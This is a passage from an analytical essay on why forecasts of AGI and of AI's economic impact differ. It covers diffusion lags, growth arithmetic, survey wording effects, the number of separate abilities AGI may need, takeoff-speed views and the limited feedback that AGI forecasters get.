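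The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in long, well-lit, single-story buildings. But they had to put up those buildings, retrain workers and managers, and write off equipment that still worked. A summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, dates electric motors to the 1880s and the productivity gains to the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used the same case in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* applies his explanation to AI.

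A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is like the owner who replaced only the engine. It may save some time, but on this argument it won't see the larger gains until it reorganises the work.

#### Later statements

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated their argument as a claim about a "long causal chain" between what AI can do and its effects on society. They think the argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, improving an AI's design would not help if it still needed a regulator's approval. Similarly, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless people changed how they test drugs.

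They have become more explicit that AI itself may advance quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again expected the major effects "over a period of decades, not months or years".

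This position is compatible with AGI arriving soon. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects. If they are right, AGI could arrive in 2030 and most people's working lives could look much the same in 2032.

The argument's main weakness is that the chain doesn't establish how long the delay will be. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their basic claim almost tautological, since hardly anyone denies that AI has to be used before it affects the economy. Amodei, who forecasts much faster change, agrees with the claim. In February 2026 he said that AI's economic effect could be "much greater than it is" even if its abilities stopped improving, and blamed companies' slow adoption (Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026)). Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that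 the median outcome is a delay of decades, but they have not attached probabilities to it.

### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

Software can spread quickly because it needs no new buildings. Technologies have also been spreading faster over time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extended that trend to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the trend implied a typical adoption time of about ten years. But 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly after just under two years, and 30% were using it weekly about six months later.

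This is strong evidence about first use, but electricity's long delay came mainly after factories had adopted it. Intellepedia's *Ideas Fly, Adoption Walks*, which summarises a 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that the time between a technology's invention and its first use has fallen sharply over 50 years, but that how intensively people use it still varies widely, and that economic effects usually come from sustained, heavy use. In 2024, 45% of adults used generative AI, but only a few per cent of work hours involved it.

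The better reply, which Sarma and colleagues also make, is that AI could help with its own deployment. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to an old database, and a more capable one could rewrite a company's procedures and train its staff. An AI that met the usual definitions of AGI might need almost none of this, because it could take over a remote worker's job using the same email, documents and meetings. Companies could then benefit without reorganising first. New companies could also organise around AI from the start and take customers from those that adapted slowly.

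How much this would shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Suppose a hospital needs 30 months to introduce an AI system: 15 for software and data, five for training staff and ten for contracts and approval. If AI does the software and data work ten times faster, the project takes 16½ months. It can't take less than 15 unless people learn faster or the approval process changes. At an advertising agency with little to approve, the same help might remove nearly all of the delay.

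The speed of adoption could also affect when AGI arrives. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raises the possibility that AGI cannot be developed in isolation from the real world. If AI has to learn some jobs by doing them in real organisations, slow adoption would deprive its developers of the experience they need. A long pause in sales growth would also make it harder to pay for the chips on which short timelines depend. OpenAI has promised to buy roughly $750 billion of computing power this decade, according to Hindustan Times, and PYMNTS puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more.

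### Economic growth if AI advances quickly

The lowest prominent forecast of AI's effect on productivity comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks he expected AI to affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average saving on those tasks, about 14%, to get a total gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. He assumed for both figures that AI would remain much like the systems of the early 2020s. If AI took over half of all tasks, the same method would give a much larger gain.

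Economists who consider much faster progress tend to concentrate on the work that AI still can't do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks which are hard to improve may hold back growth, however cheap everything else becomes. In a simple version of this argument, the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. AI takes over a share *s* of the work at negligible cost, and the workers it replaces all move to the rest. Output per worker then rises by a factor of

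1 / (1 − *s*)

The table shows the extra growth per year if AI takes over its share in ten years or in thirty.

| Share of work AI takes over | Total gain in output | Extra growth over 10 years | Extra growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2.3% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 50% | 2-fold | 7.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% a year | 8.0% a year |

An economist who expects AI to automate half of all work in 30 years predicts the same extra growth as one who expects it to automate a fifth in ten years. In both cases, the economy would grow unusually fast for a rich country, but much more slowly than some AI researchers expect. The explosive growth they forecast would require AI to do nearly all work, and soon. The growth predicted by the formula rises without limit as *s* approaches 100%, and Aghion and his co-authors showed that growth could in theory accelerate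 without limit if AI took over every task, including research. In practice, energy, materials and the time it takes to build things would then limit growth.

Amodei's growth scenario is at the high end of the table, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast. In a 2024 essay that Murphy and colleagues quote, he called 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for.

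GDP figures need careful interpretation as evidence about AI revenue, adoption or productivity. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom. That growth came from spending on computers, software and related services, and building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively. Furman's estimate is therefore compatible with Todd's observation that AI has not yet had a large effect on the economy by making people more productive.

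### Product forecasts and AGI by 2031

You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the current world economy in about six years. They use this to show that either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, and they don't consider continued tripling a reasonable forecast. The next table starts from a run rate of $130 billion at the end of 2026 and extends several growth paths to the end of 2031.

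| Growth path | Combined run rate, end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| 30% a year | $0.5 trillion |
| Threefold, then twofold, then 50%, 25% and 25% | $1.8 trillion |
| Doubling every year | $4.2 trillion |
| Tripling every year | $32 trillion |

The last figure is about the size of today's American economy, and it is hard to see how AI companies could earn that much without something close to AGI. The second path, which follows You and Bye's description of a maturing industry, requires only very useful tools, though it still leads to a larger business than any company has today.

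Lower revenue would not rule out AGI. Suppose an AI can do the job of an accountant who earns $80,000 a year. If several companies offer such a system, competition might reduce its price to $8,000 a year, and their revenue would be only a tenth of the wages it replaced. AGI might also arrive too late in 2031 to affect that year's sales.

The date matters a great deal for most product forecasts, as the next table shows.

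| Forecast | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists 18% of US work hours by 2030 | Probably too low | Unaffected |
| Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| AI raises productivity by 0.66% in ten years | Almost certainly too low | Too low if firms adopt it within two or three years |
| Transformation takes decades | Faces a serious test by the early 2030s | Untested until the mid-2030s |

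LEAP's measure of work hours would also become misleading if AI worked without people. When an accountant uses AI for three hours, those count as three assisted hours. If AI replaces the accountant, her hours drop out of the total and the AI's hours aren't counted, so the assisted share could fall even as AI did a larger share of the work.

Anthropic's plans combine a short timeline for advanced AI with an ordinary product forecast. Amodei has forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" before the end of the decade. PYMNTS reports a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which from $81 billion requires well under a doubling each year. Companies often give investors cautious targets, and such a system might arrive too late to affect sales in 2028. Amodei may also expect customers to take several years to find uses for it. If Anthropic built the system in 2027 and then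 only just met its target, that would be the best evidence so far for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags behind capability.

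## Why the forecasts differ

Amodei's date for a "country of geniuses" is a forecast of AI capability, while Anthropic's sales target is a forecast of revenue. Most pairs of AI forecasts differ in several ways, as the table of the main cases shows.

| Forecast | Target | Evidence used | Date or median | Research feedback loop assumed? | Resolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | Own judgement, progress with agents | 2028–2029 | Not stated | Nothing |
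| Amodei, March 2025 | Nobel-level ability and all remote work | Scaling | 2027–2029 | Yes | His forecast for AI-written code held only in some places |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's findings at Anthropic, a simulation | 2027 | Yes | Events ran at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| METR's trend, extended | Month-long software tasks, half the time | Task lengths since 2019 | 2027–2028 | No | About a working week by September 2026 |
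| Metaculus, February 2026 | Four tests, one with a robot | Pooled judgement | 2033 | Left to each forecaster | Nothing |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task | Pooled judgement | 2042 | Left to each forecaster | Some milestones came early |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | Pooled judgement | 2098 | Left to each forecaster | Some milestones came early |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in every office occupation | Pooled judgement | 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each forecaster | AI beat their benchmark forecasts |
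| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Economic transformation | Earlier technologies | Decades | Would not change the answer | No large effect on GDP yet |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists | Progress in deep learning | 2021 | No | Missed, except on narrow tasks |
| Car companies, 2016–2019 | Driverless cars in service | Company plans | 2019–2021 | No | Missed |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | Best score on MATH | Pooled judgement | 12.7% in June 2022 | No | 50.3% |
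| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | Pooled judgement | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Not stated | Passed by July |

(Amodei assumes a loop because, as Sarma and colleagues describe his argument, AI that is good at coding and research helps to produce the next generation of models.)

Hassabis expects AGI more than 20 years before the LEAP experts do, but these two rows aren't enough to explain why. The definitions differ, Hassabis built an AI company while the LEAP experts sit on a panel, and only the panel's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Measuring the effect of one difference requires two forecasts that are otherwise alike, and a few pairs come close.

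### The effect of the question

The survey of AI researchers gives the clearest comparison. In December 2024, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts apparently asked different participants each question, and because it assigns questions at random, the two groups should have held similar views. Most of the 56-year gap must therefore come from the difference between the questions. Since the questions went to different people, few respondents, if any, had to give both dates and could notice that they conflicted.

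In 2023, researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job were 69 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks what the world would look like in between, when machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people but still couldn't do some ordinary job. 80,000 Hours adds that the same researchers saw about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do every task.

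Two other answers contradict each other more directly. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers gave about a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because "every task" includes everything an AI researcher does.

Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast of 2073, 26 years later than the published date for tasks alone. Nobody knows whether the combined date is more accurate. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the wording, because only one of the questions assumed that science would continue undisturbed, and the question on occupations followed a list of jobs.

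Sarma and colleagues misdescribe the first question, which makes the gap look less strange than it is. They say it asked when machines could do most professions as well as a typical person, but that wording comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey. Full automation should come later than a milestone set by that weaker standard, but not later than one set by the standard the researchers actually saw.

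A change of wording therefore moved the date by more than twice the gap between Hassabis's and LEAP's forecasts. So a 20-year gap between two differently worded forecasts is only weak evidence that the forecasters disagree about technology, though this doesn't prove that wording explains the difference between Hassabis and LEAP.

### One skill or every office job

In the same survey, LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would handle eight-hour software tasks, a narrow skill, and when it would reach AGI, a broad standard. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median was 2030 for the software tasks and 2050 for AGI, while the superforecasters' medians were 2028 and 2047. The broader standard added 20 years to the experts' median and 19 to the superforecasters'.

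Part of the 20-year difference comes from the extra length of the work. Suppose AGI must handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 250 times longer than eight hours, or about eight doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, METR's long-run rate, the extra length accounts for less than five of the 20 years. The remaining 15 or so would cover abilities that software tasks don't test, such as persuading a client or remembering last year's mistakes, and the time needed for the panel to agree that a system had met the standard.

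The experts might instead expect the doublings to slow to one every two and a half years, and then length alone would explain all 20. Their other forecasts do include a sharp slowdown after 2026. The two medians are consistent with either explanation, and they may come from different people. Also, only the AGI question was conditional, and dropping the condition would widen the gap.

### The effect of who answers

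In LEAP, experts and superforecasters gave dates for AGI that were only three years apart. Their dates for eight-hour tasks were two years apart, though the public's date was seven years later than the experts'. Among people who follow the subject, whether someone is an expert or a superforecaster seems to make little difference to their forecast.

Groups can differ more on questions about the research feedback loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 8%. When the question assumed that AI already beat human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably for the superforecasters, since the specialists' estimate was already 20%. If so, the superforecasters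 had mainly doubted that AI would become good at research, and agreed fairly closely with the specialists about what would happen if it did.

A much larger gap separates people who chose to forecast AI from those who did not. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on Metaculus's definition. In early 2025, Metaculus users, whom 80,000 Hours considers unusually interested in AI, gave a 25% chance by 2027. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so they differ in timing as well as in who made them. But timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters still gave only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, although their definition was different.

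None of these comparisons includes the people who forecast the earliest dates. Hassabis and Amodei have given dates for their own definitions, not for LEAP's, so the effect of running an AI laboratory on a person's forecast has not been measured, even though it is the first explanation most sceptics give.

### The effect of assumptions

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same simulation but enter their own estimates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

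Changing one input can move a forecast date by months. In one of their simpler methods, Lifland and colleagues measured how much AI's speed-up of research grows with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extrapolated that growth. The method gives a date of December 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher if employees' reports of their own productivity are accurate. The date moves to July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that all the speed-up is recent.

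Without the feedback loop, Kokotajlo's doubling time and required horizon give an automated coder in March 2029, about nine months later than his median. This gap is only a rough estimate of the loop's effect, because his median also reflects his uncertainty about every other input. The loop should matter more in the later stages, when AI both writes the code and chooses the experiments.

Two colleagues who accept the same model don't represent the range of possible assumptions. An error in the model's structure would shift both of their forecast dates, and a sceptic like Tadepalli would enter very different numbers into the model.

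None of these effects fully explains why Hassabis and LEAP differ. The breadth of the target strongly affects forecasts, but Hassabis's definition is at least as broad as LEAP's. They may disagree about how much harder a broad target is to reach than a narrow one.

### Ten abilities by 2031

Suppose that AGI needs ten abilities, and that each has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If the ten are independent, the chance of having them all is

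0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Suppose AGI requires several abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2031. The chance of having them all by then is 90% if they arrive together or not at all, but lower if they arrive independently. Two forecasters could therefore agree about each ability while only one expects AGI soon. Either could also expect AI to pass any particular test by 2031, so a confident benchmark forecast is compatible with a much later date for AGI.

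Between these extremes, several abilities might depend on the same advance. The next table gives each separate advance a 90% chance.

| Separate advances needed | Chance of all ten abilities by 2031 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 1 | 90% |

People who believe in a general learning method expect AGI to require few separate advances. Companies train one model on text, images and practice problems, and larger training runs have improved its reading, mathematics and programming at the same time. They think the model learns something general about intelligence, and that problems such as a chip shortage would delay all ten abilities at once.

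Sceptics expect something nearer to ten. If continual learning, long-range planning and an understanding of physical objects each need a separate invention, solving one would do little to help solve the others. A company might even make slower progress on continual learning because it had assigned its best researchers to planning.

If each of the ten abilities has a 90% chance of arriving by 2031 and they all arrive together, there is a 10% chance that none arrives by then. If they are independent, the chance of getting none is one in ten billion, and the most likely shortfall is a system that lacks one or two of them. Amodei's forecast, which leaves little probability for the years just after 2029, fits better with the abilities arriving together.

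The example's assumption that every ability has the same odds is generous. If nine abilities each have a 95% chance and continual learning has only 40%, the chance of getting all ten is about 25% when they are independent. Even if the abilities are closely linked, that chance can't exceed 40%, because AGI can't arrive before the last of them does. A forecaster who doubts just one necessary ability should therefore have a long timeline, even if she is optimistic about the other nine.

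#### Evidence on whether abilities arrive together

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks or improves at many kinds of work at once. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did more than 6,000 tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gains were broad, with little evidence of sudden jumps.

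This supports the believers, but only for some kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their study leaves out many of the abilities that sceptics think AI lacks. They project success rates of 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030, at a quality they call minimally sufficient. LEAP's definition sets a much higher standard and requires AI to meet it in every office occupation, not just on average.

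The scores that Hendrycks and his co-authors gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest a mixed answer, since seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models and three did not. If the seven share one cause and the other three each need a separate advance, the example gives a 66% chance of AGI by 2031. If the two kinds of long-term memory have a common solution, the chance rises to 73%. These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows whether any of the chances is 90%, but they show how much the argument depends on a few abilities that have hardly improved.

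### Disagreements under a single definition

Sarma and colleagues find that people who agree on what AGI means still disagree on three questions: whether current methods can produce it, how fast it would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve once it reached human level at important tasks. They use the answers to describe four typical positions.

| Position | Are present methods enough? | How fast will AI spread? | How fast will AI improve? | Implied date |
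|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably quickly | Quickly, because AI speeds up research | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, more optimistic | Not without some new ideas | Uncertain | Gradually | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, more sceptical | No | Not specified | Too early to ask | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slowly | Perhaps quickly inside laboratories | Transformation in the 2040s or later |

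#### Capability

The first disagreement is about whether more computing power and data will keep improving models, and whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise for years and still think this won't produce AGI. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech reports that 19% thought current methods were enough and another 26% thought they might be.

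Sarma and colleagues describe an especially strong form of scepticism, the view that present models fall short of AGI and also can't invent the methods that would reach it. If that is right, automating AI research will not help much, because the AI would run known kinds of experiment faster while people still had to supply the important new idea. METR's measurements of faster progress on well-defined tasks don't refute this, because those tasks don't require a new kind of AI.

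LeCun, who thinks new methods are necessary, still wrote in 2024 that reaching human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". He added that it could take much longer, but his central guess was well before LEAP's date of 2050.

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Both sides predict higher scores on familiar tests, so the useful result would be whether these models can handle unfamiliar problems that take many steps. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is limited evidence for the optimists.

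#### Diffusion

People also disagree about economic growth even when they assume the same progress in AI. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, no group expected AI to speed up growth. In the rapid scenario, every group expected a substantial gain, but only the AI specialists forecast growth above 4% a year.

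*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) appears to cover the same survey but makes it sound more dramatic, with growth at levels not seen since the Second World War and fewer people in the labour force. Both accounts can be accurate, because growth of 4% a year would be remarkable for a rich country but disappointing to someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth.

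Today's economic data can't easily settle the argument, because productivity should have changed little by now whether AI will transform the economy slowly or companies are still reorganising and the gains will come later. The disagreement matters for forecasts of AGI itself mainly when the definition requires a product on sale, as LEAP's does.

#### Speed of improvement

Some researchers expect AI to improve gradually after it reaches human level, and others expect a sudden acceleration inside the laboratories. A third group expects limits on hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI can do all the research. Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and even his "slow" takeoff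 would be very fast by historical standards, with output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

The disagreement also affects the date of AGI, because AI may automate much of AI research before it can do every other job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates more than 90% of its AI research work is at or above the level it calls "AI collaborates". Work that Claude leads, which is one level higher, made up only 26% in August. The threshold is therefore hard to apply, because Anthropic has either easily passed it or is only about halfway there, depending on which level counts as substantial automation.

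Such figures also measure effort more than results. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the company may need the extra work just to maintain its old pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat more automation as only partial evidence that AI will improve faster.

### Learning from mistakes

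People who forecast benchmarks can find out within months that they were wrong. Todd, for example, had corrected his early mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

Forecasters of AGI get much less feedback than forecasters of narrow or generative AI, and it is one-sided. So far, critics have only been able to show that a forecast was too early, such as a prediction of AGI by 2025, because nobody can show that a date of 2050 is too late until AGI arrives. This makes long timelines look safer than they may be.

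Even a clear result in 2031 would be limited evidence about whose AGI forecasts were better. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 50% chance by then, Ben gives it 10%, and an observer starts out trusting them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive, the observer should think Ben had the better forecast with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If it does arrive, the probability that Anna had the better forecast is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If they had instead made these same forecasts about whether AI would reach each of ten unrelated benchmark targets, and AI had missed nine, the probability that Ben was the better forecaster would be 98%. Because AGI can arrive only once, its forecasters can't build the kind of record that narrow AI forecasters can build in a year or two.

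Skill at short-range forecasting may also not transfer to AGI, as Sarma and colleagues warn. AI researchers know the technology but are rarely trained forecasters, and most superforecasters lack that technical knowledge. There is no evidence yet on whether knowledge of AI or of forecasting matters more for predicting AGI.

Vague wording removes even the feedback a forecaster could have had. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* that makes predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that two of last year's ten predictions came true, five came partly true and three failed. The grading is strict, because a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But the last of the new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so Benaich will have to decide what it meant before he can grade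 it.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and researchers, which may bring it closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry, which helped make it come true. Weather forecasters can learn from their results because their forecasts don't affect the weather. People who forecast AGI will find it harder to tell whether they understood the technology or influenced it.

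In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, at or before the early end of the range Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations that month. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define the prediction precisely enough to check, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also predicted intermediate steps, with dates. Outsiders could then have started checking the forecast in 2025, and Anthropic could have learned from the results before the deadline.
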